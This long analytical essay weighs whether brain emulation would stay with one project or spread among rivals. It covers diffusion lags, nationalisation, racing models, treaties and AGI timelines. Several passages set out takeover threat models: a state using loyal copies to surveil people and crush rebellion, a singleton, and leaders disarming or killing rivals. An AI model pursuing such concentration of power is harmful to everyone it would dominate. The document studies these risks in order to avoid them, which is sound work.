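| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Three of the lags are under five months and three are at least three years. None is close to the one-year lead Hanson expected, or to the average of about 26 months. The three short lags all come from the rocket race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both countries had large programmes working on similar machines, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. If several well-funded projects were already close to an emulation when the first succeeded, a lag of a few months would be quite plausible. The fission bomb would be a better comparison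 if rivals had to start from scratch after the announcement.

The length of a lag also depends on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, nine months after the first American fusion bomb, but most of its energy didn't come from fusion. Bostrom gets a lag of 36 months by counting to the Soviet test of a true fusion bomb in 1955. People could disagree about emulation in the same way if the leader's copy stayed sane for years and the follower's couldn't remember the previous day.

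A technology may not spread widely even if a second country soon matches the first. The United States sent a person into space a month after the Soviet Union, but China, the third country to do so, took another 42 years. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Emulation could follow this pattern if a few governments controlled the chips or stopped others from using them. But rockets and bombs are poor guides to how fast a technology spreads once anyone can copy it, because a country has to build each one.

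Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be more like AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas behind public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics found the same ideas independently and described them in 1976 and 1978. The functional model might be similar if it depended on a clever idea. The discoverer could keep the secret perfectly and still lose the lead within a few years because somebody else had the same idea.

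In the same reading group, Paul Christiano argued instead that new technologies normally spread throughout the world, or remain within one country or coalition during a war. A small group that gets ahead will usually sell or lease its technology, because it is more useful when more people use it. Even in wartime, he expected countries to share technology with allies until only a handful of competing factions remained. The Manhattan Project partly fits this account, since the United States relied on British research and British scientists worked at Los Alamos.

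### Would a government take over a successful company?

In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would let a private company release emulations. He reasoned that emulations would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance. They would also outnumber human voters, so a democracy would have to either deny them the vote or hand over power to them.

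He expected the government to use national security laws to seize the technology, then fill the country's server farms with loyal copies. Some copies would operate military robots and watch the population, which would make rebellion impossible. The government's nuclear weapons would deter other countries from attacking. Meanwhile, emulated researchers would improve the technology until the government could extend its control to the rest of the world.

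This is much less tempting at present running costs, because all the advanced AI chips in the United States could do the thinking of only about 7,500 people. No government would wreck its AI industry for that. A government might still seize the project to keep it away from others, or because it expected costs to fall soon.

Bostrom also thought that governments would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a take-off. A powerful state might try to get a foreign project through theft, bribery, kidnapping or war, or destroy it if it couldn't get it. He expected an emulation project to need many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment, which would make it large and so easier to watch. One participant in the discussion led by KatjaGrace pointed out that a government may prefer racing to stopping, because it can take over the leading project more easily than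 it can find and ban every small one.

James Miller expected governments to devote trillions of dollars to "bot Manhattan Projects" once people could see that cheap emulations were coming. He worried that the American and Chinese militaries would end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that everyone slow down and take more care, but each would gain by rushing no matter what the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try, but China's growth made him doubt it.

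Katzke and Futerman (2024), writing about superintelligent AI, dispute that description of the incentives. They argue that if the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks a war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, because each side does best if both hold back and races only for fear that the other will. In that case, inspections that show each side the other is holding back may be enough to make a treaty work. In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, a state would want to rush even if it knew its rival had stopped, so the treaty would also need penalties. Shulman also wanted treaties with inspections, and the alternative he gave was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

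### Cheap labour or a weapon

Shulman asked Hanson whether governments would knowingly leave a technology in private hands if it could put everyone permanently out of work, make humans a tiny minority and overturn the world's balance of power. Shulman thought this was less likely than governments letting private citizens own nuclear missiles.

Hanson answered that emulation was a way to cut costs, "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". He thought it no more likely to produce a single winner than most other technologies that displace competitors by being cheaper. Firms and nations would adopt emulations because they were profitable.

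They disagree about what each state would expect other states to do. A government that expects its rivals to trade can buy the services of their cheap emulated engineers, much as it would buy cheap imported steel. But if it expects the first state with sole control to disarm everyone else, those engineers are a threat, and it can't safely leave its own emulation companies alone. Hanson said Miller was assuming people would believe they were in a total war, and told him that "there need not be a 'race' to 'win'". Because war had become rarer, he thought it more sensible to imagine choices by people who considered war unlikely.

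Shulman accepted that war had become rarer but doubted that the reasons would last. Rulers usually gain by trading with people or taxing them, so even selfish rulers have a reason to keep the peace. That reason would weaken if human work were worth less than the food a worker needs. Hanson replied that extinction and the fate of a human minority were relevant only if one imagined wars, but this doesn't really address Shulman's argument about why wars might become more attractive. Shulman's reason, though, applies only once emulations are cheap enough to replace most workers. Before then, governments would still depend on human taxpayers and soldiers, and would have time to make agreements.

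The history of nuclear power also weakens Hanson's contrast. Nuclear fission can generate electricity as well as destroy cities, yet in 1946 Congress put both the civilian and the military work under one federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, instead of leaving the technology to the market. But governments can also control something dangerous without owning it, as they do when they license drug companies, restrict exports and buy weapons from private firms. Shulman was probably right that no government would ignore cheap emulations, but he gave less reason to think a government would have to own them.

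### Brain science in the open

No government has yet treated brain emulation as a military secret. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was the closest thing to a state emulation programme. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer within a decade, and the EU and its partners planned to spend more than €1 billion on it.

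In July 2014, shortly after the project's leaders had removed much of the research on thought and behaviour from the core programme, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott. They objected to the project's narrow aims and to how its leaders made decisions. A mediation committee largely agreed with them the next year. The project replaced its small executive committee, which had included Markram, and concentrated more on shared tools such as brain atlases, databases and computing services. By the end it had spent about €600 million across more than a hundred institutions, but it hadn't simulated a complete human brain at anything like the detail an emulation needs.

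The Manhattan Project could overrule its scientists far more easily than the Human Brain Project could, because it had a military chief, a wartime deadline and a single product to deliver. The Human Brain Project depended on academics in many countries, who could complain in public and work on something else. A government that wanted one team to produce an emulation and keep control of it would have to organise the work very differently from the Human Brain Project.

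The American BRAIN Initiative, which also began in 2013, has never aimed to build an emulation. It has distributed more than $3 billion, mostly among university laboratories, to develop and use tools that record and map brain activity. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, but anyone can now download it. China's brain project began in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan (around $750 million) for its first five years. It also supports many institutions, which work on basic neuroscience, brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

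Public money has given many laboratories some of the skills and data that emulation needs, and a company or government that wanted to emulate a brain could hire from any of them. This favours diffusion, but mainly in scanning and basic neuroscience, which are already fairly open. It does less to spread the functional model, because none of these programmes pays for the huge, coordinated set of measurements that, according to the memo, might be necessary.

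Nuclear physics was open too until shortly before the bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction years earlier, tried to persuade other scientists to keep quiet about fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two influential papers in March and April 1939. Within days of the second, according to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Three years later, Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on the subject. Governments could close brain research just as quickly if someone emulated a mouse convincingly, but they couldn't take back the maps and methods that laboratories had already shared.

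### How governments treat AI companies

The way governments treat AI companies is the best current evidence on whether they would take over an emulation company. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters who would produce the most computer systems capable of experience in the first decade after such systems exist. Most expected companies to lead, mainly in the United States and China, so they don't seem to expect governments to do most of the building. The question assumed that the first such system would be an AI created by 2040, so the answers are weak evidence about emulation. The survey also didn't cover what a government would do if one company were far ahead.

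The US government has mostly worked with AI companies as a customer and partner. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", but it tells the Department of Energy to set up partnerships with AI companies and doesn't take any of them over.

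The government has also considered forcing companies to cooperate. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over private industry. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

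This dispute gives Shulman some support, because officials threatened to compel a leading company over something much less important than control of the technology. But they eventually cut ties with the company instead of seizing it, which they could do because several of its competitors had models nearly as good. If only one company could make emulations, the government would have no other supplier and a much stronger reason to take control.

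## Would a single project or many rivals make a fast take-off more dangerous?

A government that took over the only successful emulation company would have a workforce that nobody else could match and, at least for a while, no rival to race against. People who object to such concentration sometimes combine the claim that it makes a fast take-off more likely with the claim that it makes one worse if it happens, though either could be true without the other.

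### Who would go faster

In Shulman's formula for research that speeds itself up, a project with more hardware learns faster. Suppose one project had all of a country's AI chips and doubled its knowledge every three months. If ten projects each had a tenth of the chips and kept their results secret, each would need two and a half years to double its knowledge, assuming steady returns to research. If the ten shared everything and never duplicated work, they would progress as fast as the single project. So concentrating the chips in one project speeds up research mainly when the alternative is rivals who keep secrets from each other.

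A single project could also choose to go slowly, which is much harder with a competitor a few months behind. Competitors might take risks that a project working alone would refuse. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a Carboncopies workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of two organisations concerned with existential risk, described one such risk. He thought that giving up part of an emulation's humanity for some other advantage could set off a take-off of its own. A firm losing to its rivals would have the most reason to try this.

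The speed of a take-off also affects how concentrated the technology becomes, since rivals have less time to catch up if the take-off lasts only weeks. So we can't tell from a forecast in which one project races ahead whether concentration caused the speed or resulted from it.

### One owner

The state-run project that Shulman describes in comments reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky most clearly shows what could go wrong with a single owner. Shulman expected it to end in a singleton with the values of the national project, whose domination would be far more extreme than that of Britain or any other empire. This government would need only its copies and computers, whereas past rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate.

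The people who seized power could be insiders as well as foreign enemies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about AI, considers people at the companies that build military systems and leaders already in office. It warns that whoever is ahead could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming sources of power that nobody has used yet, or by shaping regulations while they have the influence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even an American victory in a race to superintelligent AI probably wouldn't preserve liberal democracy, partly because a race leaves too little time and openness for political oversight. Weak oversight would also be a serious problem for an emulation project if Congress knew as little about it as it once knew about the Manhattan Project.

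Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, opened the 2019 workshop with the worry that a solitary bad actor who had been emulated might become, in Wiley's summary, "a hegemonic god, of sorts". This is hard to imagine at the running costs in the 2026 memo. A single copy would think at most five times as fast as a person and occupy about 20,000 chips that somebody could switch off. The worry makes more sense if emulations become cheap while computers remain insecure, because one person could then fill other people's machines with copies.

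A powerful owner isn't necessarily a bad one. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a mind could be stronger than all others and still have no wish to kill people or tell them what to do. Shulman thought that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run a dominant project because they feared what would happen otherwise. He thought they could disarm the world's dictatorships and solve problems that competing states can't. But he accepted that a group with noble intentions might drift towards keeping most of the future's resources for itself once it had consolidated power.

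*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. A project with rivals could choose its people just as badly, but its rivals would have the means to resist it.

### Four thousand years of caution, or twenty

The best argument for a single project is that if it reached emulation well before its rivals, it could spend its lead working out how to build AI safely. In the talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation wouldn't be a stable state, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones. The world would eventually settle into totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion that people either controlled or failed to control. Projects racing to build AI might give up safety for speed.

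Salamon's example was the four-year American lead in atomic bombs. Emulations running a thousand times faster than people would experience that lead as four thousand years. At the 2026 memo's limit of five times human speed, they would experience it as twenty years. The table shows the equivalent times for shorter leads.

| Lead | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
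| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| One year | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Four months | 1 year 8 months | 33 years | 333 years |

Twenty subjective years would still be useful, especially with many copies. If a project ran 1,500 copies throughout a four-year lead, they would do 30,000 researcher-years of work. But research in which each step depends on the previous one could continue for only twenty subjective years, or five with the one-year lead Hanson expected.

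The leader would also have to know how long its lead would last. American experts expected the Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came. A cautious project that planned its safety research around their forecast would have finished only about half of that research when its rival arrived. A project that feared this mistake might cut its safety research short even when no rival was close.

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon gives three more specific reasons for hope. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could prepare by deciding whom to emulate and designing institutions that would give emulations good incentives. Fast emulations running in many copies could monitor less humanlike AIs. Emulations would also have more time to think for each unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over building AI by brute force.

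The speed limit weakens the last two reasons. If computing power doubles every two years, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 2,000 years between doublings, compared with only ten years at five times human speed. The first reason still holds, but it doesn't depend on having a single project, because any number of projects could choose their people carefully and use the same knowledge of psychology.

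### What a race does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a mathematical model that gives some idea of how much racing might matter. They designed it for AI but thought it could apply to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

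A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model's outcome is an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, *n* teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that reduces its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. A win is worth *s·e* more to it than a rival's win, so the expected gain is *ε·s·e/μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε/n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s = μ/(e·n)*. If *μ/(e·n)* is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

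The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* set at 2. At that value, skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
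| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The danger is usually greater with five teams than with two, and it falls when enmity falls. Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

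We shouldn't take the percentages as forecasts, since nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for emulation. The model also treats success as good for the winner, and includes what the winner does next only through the other teams' enmity. A project whose owner enslaved everyone else would still count as a success. So we can use the model to see how concentration might reduce accidents, but not to judge whether the reduction would be worth the danger from the owner.

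The model's many teams also do not represent diffusion, because they are competing for a prize only one can win. If each team expected to match the winner within four months, losing would matter much less to it, and it would have less reason to cut corners. Many rivals are therefore most dangerous when they all believe the technology will stay with whoever gets it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries deciding whether to build superintelligent AI, treats this belief as a separate quantity. Its "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where coming first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

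Firms could still be careless when the prize is only commercial. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which competing AI firms may face pressure to put speed before safety. The danger would also continue after emulation spread, because every owner could make its own mistakes. If twenty projects each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 33 per cent. That matters if one project's mistake could harm everyone, as a badly designed AI might, but much less if the mistake is an emulation that goes mad and stops working.

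### Trade, self-interest and human values

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected self-interest to discourage even a dominant nation from "capricious devastation", as it always had. A country that destroys its customers loses their trade. If emulations spread to many owners, that would add to this protection, because an owner who attacked others would face opponents who also had emulations.

On trade, Shulman replied that human work might become worth less than the food a worker needs. He expected most leading groups to disarm other people and kill only as needed to stop anyone else from developing the same technology, rather than begin by killing everyone. Hanson had asked Yudkowsky what social science showed that the poor would immediately exterminate the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved murdering and robbing an unusually prosperous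 minority. Humans living on the income from emulated labour would be such a minority.

Diffusion would not make human labour valuable again, but it could give people other protections, such as courts that no single owner controls and foreign governments that can fight back. These seem more dependable than one owner's goodwill, though they would be weaker if attacking were much easier than defending. James Miller raised this possibility in the 2008 comments, and Shulman answered that it would lead states to disarm others and keep them from catching up. If so, diffusion could lead back to concentration.

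Competition might also change what people value, even if nobody fought. Salamon referred to Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution", about a world where engineers can produce job skills without the traits that usually accompany them. Suppose a firm could remove an emulation's interest in music and friendship and get two more hours of work a day from it. Firms that refused would have higher costs and might go bankrupt, even if everyone involved thought the change was a loss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that people who don't make power a priority are likely to lose influence to those who do, which might be catastrophic even if their AI does what they want.

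A singleton could ban such changes, and cooperating governments might be able to as well. Shulman wrote in his 2010 paper on superorganisms that groups of loyal copies might override human values, but might also help solve problems that require the whole world to coordinate. The erosion of values would probably be slower than a military takeover and easier to notice, so people would have more time to respond. But they would need to respond together, because a country that acted alone would have the same problem as the firm that refused.

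At the 2019 workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people would control AI more safely than the public. He noted that the people now in charge are corporate and military leaders whom nobody selected for wisdom, and he favoured democratic control. Wiley was unconvinced, because crowds can become mobs and a majority may treat minorities badly. Whether control is elite or democratic is a separate question from how widely emulation spreads, since a hundred companies could own emulations without answering to voters, and a democratic world government could keep the technology to itself.

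### Treaties with inspectors

Shulman wanted treaties backed by inspection as an alternative to both a single winner and an unrestrained race. In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argued for open, coordinated development of emulation to avoid arms races and "deadly mistakes".

Inspectors would have plenty to look for at present costs. A scanning factory might need 16,000 microscopes, and each copy would run on thousands of chips with fast links between them. Analysts can already estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images of its cooling equipment. It would be harder to tell from outside whether the chips were running an emulation or an ordinary AI model, so inspectors would need access to the building or the software. If the cost of a copy fell a thousandfold, each copy would need only 20 chips, and a government could hide a few almost anywhere. States would therefore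 have a better chance of agreeing on inspections before emulations became cheap.

The racing model suggests that inspections could cause a problem by revealing how close each side is to success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also finds that a front-runner who is confident about the capability it needs might be encouraged to race. A treaty could reduce this problem by having inspectors check each side's precautions and count its copies without publishing its research. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder to build. They think an agreement could let teams take more precautions than they would choose alone, and they also suggest merging projects.

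A merged project would be a form of concentration, but several countries would share control of it. They would have to agree on who could give the copies orders and on what would happen if one member was outvoted. The Soviet Union objected to international control of nuclear technology partly because it could be outvoted. If countries kept separate projects under common limits, each could still defend itself, but any of them could also break the limits. No treaty removes both dangers, though either kind would give states more time than an open race would.

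### Whether to hurry emulation along

People who think emulation would be safer than designed AI might want it to arrive first. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop held with the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AI. At a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit, most of the Singularity Institute, the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a few others spent more than ten hours discussing whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. They tentatively advised against it.

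The institute's report on the workshop put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14 per cent if designed AI came first, whether or not its makers had built it to be friendly. The report acknowledged that emulation could open up safer ways to develop AI. Timing was the deciding consideration, because participants thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, leaving less time to prepare. They also expected researchers to produce brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person, before anyone had a full emulation.

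The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it gathered these opinions, and presented its advice as a best guess from the considerations discussed so far. The participants were a small group, mostly from an organisation that already worried about AI. Their 14 per cent records how pessimistic they were but doesn't measure the risk.

Hanson reached a different conclusion in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), where he wanted to speed up the functional model most and scanning somewhat less, and weakly favoured delaying the computers. He thought civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a central power grab during the change to emulation, but less so if computing power was the last input to arrive. He gave less weight to the danger of a single AI taking over, because he thought it unlikely. He also thought that if nobody could prove in advance that an AI was safe, numerous and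 fast people would control it better, and emulations could be both. This argument supports having many emulations, but one project could own them all.

The 2011 workshop's advice depends on how much emulation research helps AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supports the advice, arguing that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, because it would improve AI without producing an emulation. At the 2019 workshop, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, since it can reproduce what neurons do without explaining how they produce intelligence. The evidence since 2011 fits their view better, because companies have made enormous progress in AI without waiting for brain maps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would probably bring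 advanced AI forward by only about a day. If that is right, emulation's effect on AI, which decided the 2011 workshop's advice, now matters very little.

The report also led to an online exchange between Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who had both worked on how a safe AI should make decisions. Dai argued that safety-minded researchers would have a better chance in a race for emulation than in a race to build AI. In an AI race, they would need far more people and computers than their competitors, because making an AI safe is much harder than making one. In an emulation race, everyone faces the same problem, so a small advantage might be enough to win. Dai added that whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush into building AI, even if they hadn't started out worrying about safety, because they would already have most of what they wanted and could take time to think.

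Nesov replied that emulation would give extra time to dangerous projects as well as careful ones. It would improve the odds only if the careful researchers obtained more emulations than all their competitors, which he thought was about as unlikely as solving the safety problem beforehand. He suggested "natural stupidity" as the reason a winner would rush into AI. He therefore saw a reason to develop some of the theory before emulation arrived, so that a winner would regard deliberate delay as respectable.

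Nesov's doubts look stronger now. A race for emulation may be fairer than a race for safe AI, but it would still favour whoever could get $10 billion and tens of thousands of chips, and the companies that can are already racing to build AI. Winning would also bring less benefit than either man assumed. Nesov thought a group that dominated emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on safety, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years for researchers without emulation. At five times human speed, the group would have to stay dominant for ten years to get even 50 subjective years.

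## What changes if advanced AI arrives before brain emulation?

In 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about a race among emulation projects only. Hanson assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence would arrive in the meantime, and Shulman imagined emulated researchers writing superhuman AI. Most recent forecasters instead expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) well before anyone emulates a human. AGI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain, and that can do most human intellectual work.

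### Which comes first

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025, asking for probabilities and the reasoning behind them. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 academics from fields such as philosophy and cognitive science. The survey defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Both a conscious emulation and a conscious AI would therefore count. The table gives the median answers.

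| Kind of system | Chance that some could be conscious in principle | Chance of being the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired chips | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

Participants were most confident in brain simulation as a route to consciousness, but didn't expect it soon. One mentioned the Human Brain Project's failure to reach its goals. Another thought emulation could come before AGI only if countries agreed to stop developing AGI through machine learning.

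In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median probability that any digital mind would arrive before AGI was 27.5 per cent. Emulation is only one way to make a digital mind, so the participants probably thought a conscious emulation even less likely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad didn't ask about that directly, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Expectations about the order could also change again. One participant noted that before large language models, people had expected digital minds to come first.

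The other main forecast comes from Max Schons, who led the work on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In his essay for Asimov Press, he expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly's brain or a similarly small one within three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If it succeeds, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the end of the century.

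Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic brain wouldn't have any particular engineer's skills or memories, so it wouldn't be the worker Hanson and Shulman had in mind.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* largely follows Schons's dates for emulation and predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten. Even if emulation arrives on time, it would come roughly a decade after AGI. It could come sooner if somebody spent as much on it as companies now spend on AI, but the memo calls this unlikely before AGI.

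### A year in the laboratory

AGI would shorten the wait for emulation. It could trace neurons through the images almost for free and design much better experiments. It couldn't make neurons grow faster, though, and the memo divides the remaining work into three stages that mostly have to follow one another:

| Stage | Time needed with superintelligent AI |
|---|---|
| Find and check the rules for how neurons change, using two to four batches of cells | 3–12 months |
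| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then compare its behaviour with the original's | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. This is close to the memo's overall estimate of at least six months and easily more than a year, although the estimate in its summary is "several years". A careful project might also emulate a monkey before destroying a human brain.

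A superintelligent AI might invent a faster way to scan a brain. The memo calls this unlikely, because the details that make a brain one person's are about 15 nanometres across and spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, but it also says the search for alternatives was not very thorough. On the other hand, the schedule assumes AI far better than human scientists. AGI that only matched them would probably take longer.

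The first emulation would have to compete with AI for work. The roughly 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. At current prices, an AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, making it about a million times as expensive. The AI's first draft might be worse, but a company could get a hundred drafts for a few dollars.

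### Who would control emulation after AGI

The memo doesn't discuss who would own the first emulation. If it is right about the costs and about AI arriving first, we can infer that whoever controls AI, laboratories and factories would largely control emulation too.

If one company or government had AGI and could keep everyone else from getting it, it could probably also decide whether anyone made emulations. If a dozen had AGI of similar quality, several could start emulation projects at about the same time. They would all have good artificial neuroscientists, so the winner would probably be whoever could get the microscopes and process the tissue fastest. According to the memo, a laboratory would have to process a human brain as about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Doing this in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers or the equivalent in robots. An AI company with no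 laboratories would need a partner that had them.

The first project might still be a year or more ahead of the next, but its lead would matter much less than it seemed to in 2008. Shulman's argument requires emulations to be the cheapest good researchers available. Once AI can do the same research for a tiny fraction of the price, a project that uses emulations for research would fall behind one that uses AI. A rival with no emulations could keep up if its AI was as good.

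Emulation would also no longer be the likely cause of a fast take-off. If AGI caused one, it would probably be over, or nearly over, before anyone finished the laboratory work emulation requires. If AGI led to slower growth instead, emulations would join an economy that already had huge numbers of artificial workers, and adding a few thousand expensive emulations would make little difference.

All of this is inferred from uncertain forecasts. It would be wrong if AI stopped improving for decades while brain science continued, or if AGI were bad at some important work that emulated people could do.

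### If governments stop AI but allow emulation

The clearest exception is a moratorium on further AI development that leaves emulation legal. The memo treats this as the best case for investing in emulation, but an unlikely one. It gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that world politics would permit a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 per cent.

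The moratorium would also have to last until emulation is ready. Suppose emulation takes *T* months to build, and the moratorium has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing in any month. The chance that emulation arrives before the moratorium collapses is *e^(−hT)*. If *T* is 12 and the moratorium's expected duration is one year, *h* is 1/12 and the chance is about 37 per cent. If the expected duration is five years, the chance is about 82 per cent.

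Early investment would hardly change these odds. The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI arrives would make emulation ready only about 0.3 months sooner, since AGI could redo most of the work. Shortening the wait by *Δ* months raises the chance of finishing in time by roughly *Δ·h·e^(−hT)*. For a 0.3-month reduction, the increase is at most 0.9 percentage points, which occurs when *h* is 1/*T*.

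Twelve months is a reasonable figure for *T* only if the moratorium begins after AI has become good enough to do most of the science. If governments had stopped AI development in 2026, emulation might not have arrived until the late 2040s or much later, so the moratorium would have had to last for decades.

During a successful moratorium, emulation could again be the fastest route to a huge new workforce, and the dispute between Hanson and Shulman would matter as much as it did in 2008. But governments would have much more say in the outcome, because the inspectors enforcing the moratorium would probably notice a project using 20,000 chips. Officials might also worry that emulated researchers would secretly work on AI. Governments would probably license a few projects or run one themselves.

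Emulation might not be allowed at all. Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, and opinions were mixed but slightly favourable. That moratorium would cover conscious emulations as well as conscious AI.

### Particular people, or much cheaper copies

Some people might want an emulation because of whose mind it is. A family that hoped to keep a dying relative wouldn't accept an AI instead, however capable. According to the memo, a specific person's identity and human values could set an emulation apart from AI, but they probably wouldn't matter much while AGI is new. For example, researchers who want to understand human values can already interview living people, without killing anyone for a brain scan.

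This kind of demand could spread emulation to hospitals and private companies without giving any of them a decisive advantage, because their customers wouldn't be buying a workforce. A few files would still be dangerous if stolen. Another country could question an emulation of a defence minister about military secrets, even if AI could do the minister's job better. Generic emulations would be no use for either purpose, so this market couldn't develop until projects could preserve a particular person's memories.

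Emulations might also become cheap enough to compete with AI. If better software cut the hardware for one copy a thousandfold, to 20 chips, an emulation would need only slightly more than a leading AI model uses now. Cheaper chips wouldn't close the gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. According to the memo, emulations will probably never catch up, even if developers train smaller networks to imitate them. Brains evolved under limits that chips don't have, such as slow chemical signals, and much of what brains do has nothing to do with abstract thought. AI would probably also have improved by the time anyone found a thousandfold saving.

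### What AI developers might take from brain research

Participants in the 2011 workshop feared that work on emulation would bring advanced AI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how that could happen. A project must learn to emulate parts of a brain before it can emulate a whole one. Those parts could be as small as a single neuron, if the model accurately showed how the neuron changes over a long time. AI developers could use whatever made their systems more capable and ignore the rest, whereas an emulation needs nearly everything to work. The post therefore argues that a project is much more likely to help AI developers than to finish an emulation.

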